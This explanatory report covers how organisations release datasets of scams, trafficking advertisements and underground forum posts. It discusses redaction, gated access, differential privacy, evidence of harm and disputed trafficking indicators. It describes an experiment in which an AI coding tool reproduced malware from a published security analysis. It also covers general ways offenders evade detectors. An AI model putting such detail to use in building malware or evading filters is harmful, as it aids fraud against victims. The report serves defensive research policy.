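# Publishing catalogues of scam and exploitation patterns: release tiers, redaction, access controls and the evidence of harm

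## What these catalogues are and how publishing one can help or harm

A catalogue of scam or exploitation patterns is an organised collection of examples or descriptions of abuse, such as fraudulent text messages, advertisements that may involve trafficking, code words and links to fake banking pages. Phone companies, universities, charities and security firms compile them, mostly to develop detectors, meaning people, rules or trained models that pick out abusive content or behaviour. Offenders can also read a published catalogue, so its compilers have to decide how much to release and to whom, usually without knowing what offenders would do with it.

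### An example record

The record below is invented, but its fields resemble those that researchers use for scam texts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | Your parcel is on hold. Pay the [amount] fee today at [URL] or call [phone number]. |
| Category | Scam, parcel delivery |
| Claimed sender | [courier company] |
| Lure | Authority, urgency |
| Outcome | Recipient reported it and lost no money |

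Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, labelled real messages in much this way. A mobile operator gave them 1.35 million reports that people in the UK had sent over four months of 2024 to 7726, the number for reporting suspicious texts and calls. A language model sorted the scam texts by type, lure and the brand the sender imitated. Scams that unfold over a longer conversation need more fields. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark built from public reports to the US website BBB Scam Tracker, records the victim's account, each round of contact and reply, how the scam ended and whether the scammer succeeded. Few reports hold that much detail, so the benchmark includes only 11,573 of the initial 177,989.

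A model trained on one such record learns almost nothing. Trained on thousands of them along with genuine courier notices, it can learn that the word "parcel" appears in both, but that an unexpected fee, a link and a same-day deadline rarely appear together in the genuine ones. An offender who reads a record can learn the outline of a scheme and, from the labels, which features analysts treat as signs of a scam. Someone who already sends parcel scams gains nothing from the outline and perhaps a little from the labels, while a newcomer probably benefits only from the outline.

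### Why detectors need shared examples

The obvious use of a catalogue is to train a model. Testing the model requires further examples that were not in its training data, and comparing teams fairly requires giving them all the same examples. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of attempts to detect lies by computer, found that 162 of the reports it covered (56%) reanalysed existing datasets, while 99 collected new data. The review recommends shared tasks, in which competing teams work on the same problem with the same dataset and constraints. This gives readers less reason to suspect that a good result came from one team's convenient choices.

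Outsiders also need the data to catch mistakes. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports an audit of an existing set of 1,200 labelled text messages, which found 20 wrong labels. Eighteen of those were phishing messages (attempts to trick people into giving up personal details) labelled as legitimate or as ordinary spam, so a detector that identified them correctly would have scored lower. Publishers can sometimes allow this kind of checking without releasing anything dangerous. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) reports a repeat of an earlier study, which was possible because the original team had published cleaned logs of the requests that 330,000 malicious programs made to the operating system, while keeping the programs private.

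When little scam data is public, researchers keep reusing the same old examples. Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, examined 15 public datasets used to study scam texts. One, from 2022, shares 4,753 of its 5,971 messages with a collection from 2011, and fewer than 2% of the messages in that older collection contain a link. A detector's high score on either dataset is poor evidence of how it would handle the texts people receive now. Part of the shortage comes from the need to protect victims' privacy. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) notes that personal information in scam data limits large-scale sharing, and its own dataset relies mainly on messages that people had posted online themselves.

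### How a catalogue can help an offender

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A catalogue of abuse can cause or enable harm in five ways.

Publishing a complete account of a fraud, from first message to last payment, can teach readers how to run one. A catalogue can also reveal what detectors look for. A scammer who learns that a filter relies on links can write messages without them.

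A catalogue can also let offenders check whether a particular item is listed, and so whether it is still safe for them to use. Criminals used a similar service, AVCheck, to test whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. US and Dutch authorities took the site down in 2025, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet.

Names and phone numbers left in the records expose victims. Military Consumer, a US government advice site, warns that fraudsters who promise to recover lost money buy lists of people who have already paid a scammer. AARP, the American organisation for older people, described a researcher's analysis of scammers' own lists of 1.3 million US residents, 62% of whom had been scammed more than once. Those lists came from criminals rather than a research dataset, so they are evidence that exposure is dangerous, but not of how often catalogues cause it.

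A catalogue can also supply text to train or prompt a language model. Robert McArdle of the security company Trend Micro told Assured Intelligence (2025) that the industry's detailed papers are "effectively a specification for what the malware does", and a coding model works better with a more detailed specification.

### Controls on release

Publishers can limit these effects in several ways, which they often combine in release tiers. Each tier is a level of access, such as public, on application, members only or internal, with its own conditions.

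Withholding means leaving material out. *Algospeak* is coded wording that people use to get past content moderation. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a release that omits the recipes most effective at evasion, contains only artificial examples and is open only under controlled access. One risk of withholding is that an adversary who notices the gap may conclude that the missing part is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

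Redaction means removing or masking parts of a record before release. The operator that supplied data to Agarwal and colleagues removed personal details and shared only the domain name of each link, since the full address might contain something like a phone number. Redaction also removes useful information. With the link in the example record masked, readers can't visit the page and other researchers can't check where it led.

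Synthetic data are artificial records made by statistical methods, language models or actors to resemble real ones. Banks especially need such data because law, privacy and competition keep them from sharing customers' transactions. However, *Tide* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial money-laundering data, reports that existing generators often ignore the timing of payments.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or link, which lets two parties match copies without exchanging the original. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (2019) describes a version of Google Safe Browsing in which a user's device stores only the first bytes of each blocked link's hash and requests the full hash from Google when those bytes match. However, anyone who has a link can compute its hash, so people can still check links one by one against a public list of hashes.

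Under gated access, recipients must identify themselves or accept conditions before they get the data. The conditions are usually set out in a data use agreement, a contract that limits how recipients may use the data and normally forbids passing them on. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), a thesis that uses old escort advertisements to link possible traffickers, has a public description of its data, but researchers must sign non-disclosure and data protection agreements to get the advertisements. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre also requires a signed agreement, partly because open release could put both researchers and forum members at risk (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023).

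Delay means holding a record back until the scheme has gone out of use or defenders have had time to adapt. A publisher can widen access later but can hardly narrow it. It can stop further downloads of a spreadsheet of scam messages, but it cannot revoke the copies already made. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI models that anyone can download.

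### Grades of evidence and counterfactual gain

People who argue about release often treat four rather different kinds of evidence as if they were one.

The weakest evidence of harm is a warning from someone with relevant knowledge that offenders could use a publication. *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, for example, warns that disclosing detection methods may enable evasion. Such warnings may well be right, but people can make them without having observed anything.

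Laboratory evidence goes further by showing, under test conditions, that a publication can help with a harmful task. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues gave an AI coding tool Trend Micro's own published analysis of an espionage group's software and asked it to write something similar. The output resembled the group's software to the extent that the report described it, and more detailed reports produced closer copies. A skilled person still had to finish the code, but this finding is the most likely to be out of date because the experiment used a 2025 model.

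A reaction counts as documented only if there is some trace of offenders reading the publication or responding to it. Flores and colleagues point to the Conti leaks, internal records of a ransomware gang, which include several discussions of security companies' public posts and so are good evidence that the gang read them. They also say that attackers use such posts to improve, but give no example of a change that followed from one.

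The strongest grade of evidence is a measured change in abuse relative to a comparison group. A researcher might track reports of a scam that a catalogue described and a similar scam that it left out, before and after publication. If only reports of the first rose, the catalogue would be a plausible cause. Claims of benefit need the same kind of evidence, since a catalogue can raise a detector's score on a test set without reducing the number of people who lose money.

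All four grades bear on one quantity, the counterfactual gain: what an offender gets from a publication beyond what they already knew or could easily find. For a task that either succeeds or fails, it is a subtraction:

gain = P(success with the catalogue and all other sources) − P(success with all other sources alone)

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same idea, which they call "marginal risk", to open AI models. They ask how much risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, and found that most of it did not clearly answer that question.

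Finding out how much a resource helps people requires a comparison group, as a biology trial shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet and AI models or the internet alone, and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Without the comparison group, those four successes might have looked like alarming evidence that AI helped. The trial does not settle whether it did. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which leaves room for a sizeable effect in either direction, and the models were those of mid-2025. The Trend Micro experiment reports no matching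 attempt without the published analysis, so it shows that the analysis was usable but not how much it helped.

Publishing a catalogue can help scammers even when the material is already public. Bostrom calls this an "attention hazard". An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and faces a long search for the effective ones, so drawing attention to a few potent possibilities can help. A catalogue that sorts scams by how often they succeed would shorten that search.

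Offenders can gain from a catalogue in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk from attacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Similarly, an outline of a scheme might bring in new offenders, knowledge of a filter might raise the chance of success, and a list of past victims might increase the damage. Formal models of disclosure weigh these gains against the gains to defenders, but the estimates available for them are still rough. The 2025 study estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of its nine scenarios, but it advised against using its exact figures for decisions.

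### Why harm is hard to measure

Offenders rarely say what they read. Researchers know about the Conti gang's reading only because somebody leaked its records. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the gang as a business, notes that the usernames in the records are pseudonyms and hard to tie to real people, which makes it difficult to link a blog post a member read to a later crime.

Abuse also changes for many reasons at once. In March 2023 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted an order on blocking illegal texts, with a deadline in September. Pritom and colleagues cite research that found a marked spike in phishing messages between those dates on public SMS gateways, which are websites that receive texts on shared numbers. Phone carriers had meanwhile made it harder to send bulk business texts, which pushed scammers towards ordinary person-to-person messages. If a university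 had published a catalogue of scam texts that April, the summer's rise would have come after the release but could have been unrelated to it.

Agarwal and colleagues had a similar difficulty explaining why most of the scam texts that reached users contained no link. They hypothesise that operators had become good at blocking links. That is plausible, but their data covered four months at a single operator. During those months the operator also added Google's one-click reporting, a change that can increase the number of reports even when the number of scams stays the same.

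## Datasets of advertisements linked to human trafficking

Sex traffickers often advertise their victims on the same websites that independent sex workers use, such as Backpage, a US classified-advertising site that the FBI shut down in 2018. Around 2017, such sites carried tens of thousands of sex advertisements a day in the United States and Canada. *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (Tong, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector trained to pick out suspicious ones for the police.

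Under US federal law, sex trafficking means drawing an adult into commercial sex through force, fraud or coercion, or drawing in anyone under 18 by any means. An advertisement rarely shows any of this. It contains text, often with a phone number and a few photographs, and the person who posted it may be the person pictured, a trafficker, or a victim following orders. Compilers of these datasets therefore struggle to tell which records involve abuse. Their records also mostly describe victims and sex workers, whereas scam catalogues mostly contain the scammers' own words.

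### Four collections and their terms

Tong and colleagues built Trafficking-10k with Marinus Analytics, which supplied and labelled the advertisements. Three annotators with experience of trafficking work rated whether each of 10,249 advertisements was suspicious, on a seven-point scale from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". They marked 3,257 as suspicious, almost a third of the random sample. The dataset also includes 60,337 images. Tong and colleagues describe no masking, and they mention phone numbers as a cue that a model might wrongly learn, which suggests that the numbers stayed in the text. Anyone who wants a copy has to email one of the authors, who can grant different levels of access. The team entirely withheld a list of 108 keywords supplied by police.

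In *IDTraffickers*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which advertisements came from the same seller, or "vendor", even when the seller changed phone numbers. They started with 513,705 Backpage advertisements from 41 US cities, posted between December 2015 and April 2016, and kept the 202,439 in which software could find a phone number. They gave advertisements the same vendor label if shared phone numbers linked them, so an advertisement with number A and another with number B count as one vendor's if a third lists both. After dropping vendors with fewer than five advertisements, they had 87,595 advertisements from 5,244 vendors. The labels do not show whether a vendor is a trafficker, and the researchers do not claim that all of them are.

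*MATCHED* (Saxena, 2024) describes a successor collection that adds images to the text. It contains 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from Backpage advertisements in seven large US cities. The data stay on Maastricht University's servers, and only the metadata and a sample file showing the format are public.

ICPSR 38328, named for its catalogue number at ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, is much smaller than the others, but its labels come from criminal cases. *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads, 7 U.S. states, 2013-2020* (Lugo-Graulich, 2024) describes 318 closed cases and 1,586 associated advertisements. For 114 of the cases, Lugo-Graulich's team read police and prosecution files and decided whether the facts met the federal definition of trafficking. The other 204 came from an existing set whose compiler had confirmed the outcomes with prosecutors.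 Applicants must sign a restricted data use agreement, explain why they want the data, and get approval or an exemption from an ethics board. Approved applicants receive coded variables, such as whether an advertisement mentions a price. When the archive published the collection in January 2024, it withheld the advertisements' text for a later release.

| Collection | Size | What the labels record | Masked or held back | Access |
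|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking-10k, Tong and colleagues | 10,249 advertisements with images | Annotators' suspicion | Police keyword list | Email request |
| IDTraffickers, Saxena and colleagues | 87,595 texts | Shared phone numbers | Phone numbers, email addresses, ages, post numbers, dates, links, all images | Non-disclosure and data protection agreements |
| MATCHED, Saxena | 27,619 texts, 55,115 images | Vendor | Contact details, advertisement numbers and ages in the text | Non-disclosure and data transfer agreements |
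| ICPSR 38328, Lugo-Graulich | 1,586 advertisements | Case outcome | Advertisement text | Data use agreement and ethics approval or exemption |

Access conditions became stricter over time, from an email in 2017 to contracts and ethics review. ICPSR 38328 has the most reliable labels but gives recipients the least raw material, because it leaves out the advertisement text that a detector would need to learn from.

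### What redaction leaves in the text

Matching advertisements to vendors depends on the original wording, so Saxena and colleagues could not strip out everything personal. They replaced each digit of a phone number with the letter N, kept the punctuation around the digits, and put placeholders where email addresses and links had been. When they checked which parts of an advertisement their model relied on, they found that it had matched one vendor's advertisements partly through the symbols the vendor habitually put in front of the digits. Deleting the whole number would have protected privacy equally well but removed that clue.

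Names, places and ethnicity were harder to mask. The team tried software that recognises names and locations in text, but punctuation, emojis, spaces and random characters made up about 47% of the elements in the advertisements, compared with 10.6% and 12.4% in two more ordinary collections. The software mistook many other words for names, and masking those words made the text noisier. The team therefore left working names, locations, ethnicities and sexual preferences in the data. IDTraffickers omits ages, so nobody can use it to check the common police belief that a low stated age is a warning sign.

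Saxena and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could use what remains after masking to harm the people advertised, because escorts often use pseudonyms and no public records of the advertisements exist now that Backpage is gone. Other organisations kept copies, however, which weakens the second reason. *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022) drew on the MEMEX archive, which held 30 million US advertisements and reviews by March 2016. A person with access to such an archive could search it for an unusual sentence from IDTraffickers and read the phone number in the unmasked copy. The search would rely on the same wording that makes the dataset useful. This is a feared harm, inferred from how the data are stored and not from any recorded case. The non-disclosure agreement is the main protection against it.

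Images are harder to redact than text, because a face can reveal a person's identity, approximate age and ethnicity. Saxena describes removing contact details and ages from the texts in MATCHED but mentions no masking of the images. The thesis built on both datasets, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, reports separate results for images with and without faces, so at least some of the images show faces. The images were also much less useful than the text for finding advertisements from the same vendor. The thesis tested its model on cities that it had not trained on, by taking one advertisement and retrieving as many others as its vendor had posted. About 74% of the retrieved advertisements came from the right vendor when it searched by text, compared with about 15% when it searched by image. Images did improve the text model during training, but on these figures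 a text-only release would keep most of the value and avoid the faces.

The age of the data is also a protection. According to the thesis, the ethics committee approved the collection largely because the advertisements were old enough that many victims and perpetrators had probably moved on or changed their details. But this also means the data describe a market that has since changed.

### Synthetic victim records and differential privacy

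Organisations that help victims cannot publish their case files, which contain the most reliable information about trafficking. IOM, the UN's migration agency, instead released the Global Synthetic Dataset, which reproduces the statistical patterns in real case files. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, limits how much the published data can reveal about any one person.

Suppose a charity reports that it has helped 12 women from a certain country who were exploited in domestic work, and a month later reports 13. A trafficker who knows that one woman escaped that month can guess that she went to the charity. Removing names would not prevent this, because the figures contained no names.

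Differential privacy deals with the problem by adding random noise to the number before publication. One person can change a count by at most one, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a difference of one. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets its size. With the usual method for counts, the noise is on average 1/ε in either direction, so at ε = 0.5 the charity's 12 might come out as 10, 13 or 15. The result satisfies this condition for every possible output:

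P(output, if her record is in the files) ≤ e^ε × P(output, if it is not)

The same inequality holds with the two sides swapped. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no published figure can be more than 1.65 times as likely with her record as without it, whatever else a trafficker knows. A trafficker who initially thought there was an even chance that she had gone to the charity could be at most about 62% sure after reading the figure.

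To get synthetic records, a publisher can compute many noisy counts, such as age group by country and country by type of exploitation, and then generate artificial people whose characteristics match them. Generating these people reveals nothing further, because it uses only the noisy counts. Each count adds to the total privacy loss, ε. If every person appears in ten counts and the publisher wants a total ε of 0.5, each count gets only 0.05, and the average noise rises from 2 to 20. Privacy loss also adds up across releases, which matters for IOM because its dataset was the third it had derived from victim records. If IOM ignored this, a reader could compare the versions to find out who had been added.

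IOM says that the method accurately preserves the statistical properties of the original records and has allowed it to share more data than before. Accuracy probably varies with the size of the count, since noise of 20 hardly affects a count of 3,000 but exceeds a count of 8. A rare combination of characteristics could identify a victim, but it may also be the first sign of a new kind of exploitation, so protecting the victim can mean losing that sign. IOM and Microsoft have also applied synthetic data to the more sensitive subject of relationships between victims and perpetrators. According to DevelopmentAid, an aid-sector site that carried the announcement, the dataset draws on the cases of more than 17,000 victims identified across 123 countries and territories.

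Differential privacy would not work for IDTraffickers, because it prevents any one person's habits from noticeably affecting what is published, and matching advertisements to a vendor depends entirely on that vendor's habits. It also does not hide patterns across groups. If many victims in the files were recruited by relatives, the synthetic data should show that to offenders as well as to charities.

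### The dispute over indicators

Police and researchers have long relied on indicators, features of an advertisement that supposedly suggest trafficking. Many spread among investigators by word of mouth, and researchers then built them into detectors without checking them against cases in which trafficking had been ruled out. Lugo-Graulich's team tested 27 indicators. They interviewed investigators and held separate discussions with trafficking survivors, sex workers who were not trafficked, and a group of police and victim advocates. They then compared advertisements from trafficking cases with other advertisements.

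Four indicators predicted trafficking after the analysis controlled for the others. An advertisement was almost 12 times as likely to come from a trafficking case if it disguised the phone number, and over five times as likely if it stated the person's ethnicity. Language assuring clients that the person was trustworthy and language suggesting youth were each associated with a likelihood over four times as high. Lugo-Graulich advises caution about language suggesting youth because police search for it when choosing what to investigate, which would make it common in their case files whether or not it indicates trafficking.

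Many of the indicators that police favour did not predict trafficking, including prices, emojis, a stated age under 23 and the mention of several people. Language about travelling or being new in town was instead associated with sex workers who were not trafficked. Photographs of people who looked suspiciously young appeared three to four times as often in the non-trafficking and unresolved advertisements as in the trafficking ones, although investigators named a youthful appearance as one of their main reasons for looking into an advertisement.

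These results are better supported than those of earlier studies, but the sample is unbalanced. Trafficking cases supplied 79% of the advertisements, and only 9% (roughly 140) came from cases that the team could class as free of trafficking. All of them were already known to the authorities. Police and victim advocates had advised the team against labelling any case negative, because investigators always miss something.

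The sample also differs from the market in which police would use the indicators. Suppose that one in every hundred escort advertisements in a city involves trafficking, so the odds are 1 to 99. If a disguised phone number multiplies the odds by 12, they become 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%. Police who followed up every such advertisement would find no trafficking in about eight cases out of nine. Even 11% is an overestimate, because the 12 compares advertisements that have the feature with those that lack it, rather than with the average advertisement. Nobody knows the real proportion of advertisements that involve trafficking, and police data cannot supply it.

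Some critics conclude that an advertisement alone cannot identify trafficking, and their best evidence is how often experts disagree. Lugo-Graulich describes a 2016 study in which a police officer and a trafficking survivor judged the same 150 advertisements. One called 38 of them positive and the other 139. They agreed on 35, or 23%, slightly less than the 29% expected if both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions. The annotators of Trafficking-10k agreed far more often, giving the same answer on 83% of a shared set of 1,000 advertisements. They scored 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When two police officers labelled some of the same advertisements, agreement with the annotators fell to 62% and alpha to 0.42. Tong and colleagues thought the gap reasonable, because officers know only their local market. Lugo-Graulich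 objects that even perfect agreement would show only that the annotators shared an opinion, since none of them knew how any case had turned out. At least two later studies trained models on the Trafficking-10k labels.

Tong and colleagues' best model reached a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 62.2%. In 1,000 advertisements, of which the annotators would suspect about 318, the model would flag about 277. The annotators would agree with about 198 of those flags, and the model would miss about 120 advertisements that they suspected. These figures measure how closely the model matches the annotators' judgments. If the annotators were wrong about what trafficking looks like, a higher score would mean that the model reproduced their mistake more closely.

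The people who build these tools mostly accept that an advertisement does not prove trafficking. Tong and colleagues present their detector as a way to narrow down a set of advertisements too large for police to read, and on their figures it would remove nearly three quarters of them. Saxena and colleagues ask police to use their results only to aid investigations, never as evidence for prosecution. Narrowing the set is a sensible aim, but it helps only if the remaining advertisements are more likely to involve trafficking than the discarded ones, and the annotators' suspicions cannot establish that.

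Vendor matching is easier to defend against the critics because its labels are based on shared phone numbers rather than opinions. The labels still contain errors, since one person can use several unconnected numbers, and Saxena and colleagues suspect that some of their separate vendors are the same. If investigators start from an advertisement in a confirmed trafficking case, the model can look for others by the same writer without anyone having to decide what trafficking looks like. If they start from an arbitrary advertisement, the model is just as good at finding every other advertisement by a sex worker who has changed numbers to avoid a stalker. The choice of starting point will soon matter in practice, as the thesis reports a collaboration to turn the research into working tools with WEB-IQ, a company that serves more than 100 law enforcement agencies.

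### Sex workers whom indicators flag by mistake

Several of the failed indicators are things sex workers do for safety. Survivors in Lugo-Graulich's discussions thought seeing clients only at one's own place could mean a trafficker was watching. Sex workers said it let them control the room, and that going to a client was more dangerous. They gave similar reasons for screening clients and travelling with a colleague. A detector that flags these habits picks out the more careful workers and gives those who learn of it a reason to stop taking precautions.

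The evidence that mistaken flags do harm comes mainly from testimony. Sex workers told Lugo-Graulich's team that police frequently arrest people who are not trafficked, especially in sting operations, and that the charges damage their livelihoods. One participant said in 2018 that prosecutors could use almost any of the indicators then in use against a sex worker in court. Victim advocates said that victims often face trafficking charges for posting an advertisement, even when someone forced them to. These firsthand accounts are stronger evidence than a prediction, but they do not show how many arrests began with an indicator, or whether any began with a detector trained on one of these datasets. There is better evidence that investigators were using indicators that failed when tested.

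One participant feared that publishing the test would give police another tool to use against sex workers, however carefully the researchers presented it. Others hoped that it would discredit the indicators that police already used. Lugo-Graulich's team published the findings with a short guide that tells investigators to combine advertisements with other evidence.

### Whether published indicators teach traffickers

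The usual argument for keeping indicators secret is that traffickers will read them and change their advertisements. Tong and colleagues say that traffickers know police use keyword lists and switch to new words in response, but they cite no source and give no example. Survivors told Lugo-Graulich's team that traffickers were "five steps ahead" of the police. Neither account documents a trafficker who changed an advertisement because of a published indicator.

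There is better evidence that sellers respond to being watched. Disguised phone numbers make it harder for software to collect advertisements, and they were the strongest sign of trafficking in Lugo-Graulich's study. But people who know that police read their advertisements have reason to hide a number even if no researcher has published anything, and so do independent sex workers, who also risk arrest in most of the United States.

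Tong and colleagues kept their 108 keywords secret, while Lugo-Graulich's team published its indicators. The secret list does seem to have been informative. A simple model that used it scored 69.9% on a measure that gives equal weight to suspected and unsuspected advertisements, on which guessing scores 50%. The same kind of model scored 62.5% with 108 words that a program had picked from the dataset. A trafficker with the police list would therefore have learned something that was not obvious from the advertisements. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the words indicate trafficking or only what police believe about it. Lugo-Graulich's team could test 27 indicators partly because earlier researchers had published theirs, and most of the well-known ones turned out to be poor.

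Lugo-Graulich's report and the guide for investigators are both free online, including the four indicators that worked. In principle, this allows the kind of test that the secrecy argument lacks. Several organisations collect escort advertisements every day, so a researcher could compare how the use of the four indicators, and of features the report never mentioned, changed after its publication in October 2022. The result would need careful interpretation, because survivors said that sellers copy one another's advertisements when a style brings in business, so a phrase can spread or disappear for reasons unrelated to the police.

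## The Cambridge archive of underground forum posts

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a research group in the University of Cambridge's computer science department, collects data on online crime and shares it with academics elsewhere. Ross Anderson and Richard Clayton founded it in 2015, when much cybercrime research relied on one-off datasets that others could not check. Its main dataset, CrimeBB, is an archive of posts from underground forums. Members of these websites trade stolen accounts and hacking tools, swap advice on fraud and discuss ordinary subjects such as games. Most of the writers are offenders or curious about offending, but their posts can include victims' details, such as stolen card numbers.

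### What the archive contains

*CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) described an archive of 48 million posts from four forums, with more than 39 million from HackForums, a large English-language site. By 2025 the archive held over 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages, the oldest from 2002 (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025, *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*).

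A program automatically visits the forums and copies new posts. It saves the original pages, so the archive can keep posts that their writers later delete. It records when a post contains an image or attachment but does not download the file, which could be malware or a picture of child abuse.

As activity on forums declined, the centre began collecting from the chat services Telegram and Discord, and it now has 14 million messages from 1,521 crime-related channels. It also shares phishing emails, over 150,000 links to investment scam websites and 71.5 million posts from extremist forums.

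### Why public posts are not freely available

Anyone who registers can read most of the forums in CrimeBB, so an offender would learn little new from a copy. The University of Cambridge explains that security companies' records are different, because criminals could use them to work out what a company had detected and what it had missed.

The main danger is to the people whose posts are in the archive. Pastrana and colleagues restrict access partly because someone could use the posts to work out who is behind a username. The archive gathers remarks that a member scattered across a forum over many years into one searchable database, alongside posts from other forums. In the 2018 data, about 8,300 HackForums usernames also appeared on a game-cheating forum, although some of these matches were probably coincidences.

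Licensed researchers have since shown that parts of this are feasible. Pankow and colleagues describe one project that linked accounts through shared email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that matched short pieces of code to their authors by style. A blackmailer could start in the same way, although linking two accounts does not by itself identify their owner.

An open release might also help newcomers to crime. The centre's software labels posts by type, such as question or tutorial, and by the crime they concern. Its search tool, PostCog, lets approved users filter by these labels, so with open access a beginner could go straight to the malware tutorials. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The gain may be small, though, because the archive would give newcomers knowledge without social connections. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*,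 used CrimeBB to study how cybercriminals adopt AI and found that new forum members value the connections as much as the knowledge.

### From application to download

Applicants briefly describe their research project, and the centre checks that it is relevant, as Pete and Chua explain in *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets*. The research must aim to tackle cybercrime, according to Clayton's 2020 presentation, *Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*. The University of Cambridge then signs a licence with the applicant's institution. Clayton said he was "not very flexible" about the terms, which keeps the conditions similar for everyone but leaves little room to negotiate if a university's lawyers object.

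The licence is meant to stop recipients from passing on the raw posts or identifying the people who wrote them. It also requires recipients to acknowledge the centre in anything they publish. Once the institution has signed, the researcher can download the full text or search it through PostCog. By contrast, people approved for ICPSR 38328, the collection of advertisements from closed trafficking cases, receive only coded variables.

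The centre shares new data immediately, often before its own staff have analysed them, rather than delaying release as a safeguard. It does this because its founding director thinks two-year-old data are much less useful for studying cybercrime.

After the download, the data's safety depends on the recipient. Hughes and colleagues, who work at or with the centre, kept their copy on an encrypted server that only the project's researchers could use. They ran language models on their own machines so that no posts went to a cloud company.

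### A study under the agreement

*Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (Hassane Amadou, Legout and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what a licensed team can publish. The team, based in Morocco and France, searched 42 million HackForums posts for Bitcoin addresses, the strings of characters to which people send payments. They found 23,882 that had been used in at least one transaction. A language model running on their own hardware flagged 2,606 of these as probably criminal, and an expert who read the surrounding discussions confirmed 2,438.

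They publicly released those 2,438 addresses, along with dates, crime categories and their code, but not the posts or the members' profiles. The paper's examples are paraphrases without usernames, links or contact details, and they omitted the example of an advertisement for sexual content involving minors.

The paraphrases protect forum members less than they seem to, because each Bitcoin address is unique and HackForums is open to search engines. A reader may be able to search for an address from the list and find the original post and the poster's username. For someone without a licence, that search is also the only way to check why the team called an address criminal. The team criticises an earlier dataset for relying on private intelligence that nobody else can examine, but most of its own evidence is also unavailable to the public unless the post is still online.

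Outsiders have good reason to want to check how the addresses were classified. In the seven main categories, 1,224 of the 2,061 addresses (59%) were posted by only one member, in one thread. Many of the fraud addresses come from people who reported being cheated, and a false accusation would look much the same. The expert also checked only whether each address was criminal, not whether the model had chosen the right category.

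The list is probably of little use to offenders. They could look up their own addresses, but members posted almost no new ones after 2022, and the team's copy of the forum dates from September 2024, nearly two years before the paper.

### Use, and the record on misuse

In early 2020 Clayton counted about 100 researchers with access. By late 2025 the centre had agreements covering 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. Pankow and colleagues found 131 publications that used the centre's data, of which 65 used CrimeBB and 51 came from researchers with no current affiliation to the centre. They also report that researchers use its datasets significantly more than most open datasets in computer security, so requiring an agreement has not prevented wide use.

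Some of this work measures whether police action reduces crime. One study found that a major police operation, begun in late 2022 against websites selling attacks that overwhelm a target with traffic, immediately cut such attacks by 20–40%, but that the market recovered within about six weeks. The centre's data helped researchers measure the fall, which followed the police operation rather than any release of data.

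Pankow and colleagues report no leak or misuse in the centre's first ten years. This is only mildly reassuring, because their research questions covered uptake, results, obstacles and lessons, but not misuse. Clayton, a co-author, co-founded the centre, and licence holders are unlikely to admit misuse in a survey. A leak would also be hard to recognise, because the posts come from public websites and a copy found elsewhere could have come from someone else's scraper.

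The centre may also struggle to find the people who hold its data. When it emailed its survey to 452 current and past licence holders, 74 emails (about one in six) did not arrive. Pankow and colleagues think that many of the people it could not reach were early-career researchers who had changed universities. Their former institutions signed the licences, but may not know whether a departing student kept a copy of the data.

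### The ethics of using posts without consent

Forum members never agreed to take part in research. Pastrana and colleagues defend using the posts by arguing that collecting them involves studying a forum as a computer system, while analysing them reveals how people behave and so needs approval from an ethics committee. Their own committee exempted the collection but had to approve each project that analysed the posts.

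Asking forum members for consent would be impractical because they use pseudonyms, many accounts are inactive, and messaging everyone could count as spam. Asking the administrators might change how people behave. Pastrana and colleagues rely on guidance from the British Society of Criminology, which says researchers may not need consent if the data are publicly accessible and the research concerns collective behaviour without aiming to identify particular members.

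Both conditions leave room for argument. Researchers disagree about whether a forum is public if visitors must register. The second condition is harder to apply as methods improve. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026) used CrimeBB to sort the members of three forums into communities with shared interests, partly so that security analysts could decide which ones to investigate first. Some had between seven and 16 members. A study of seven people's shared interests is technically about collective behaviour, but it comes close to studying individuals.

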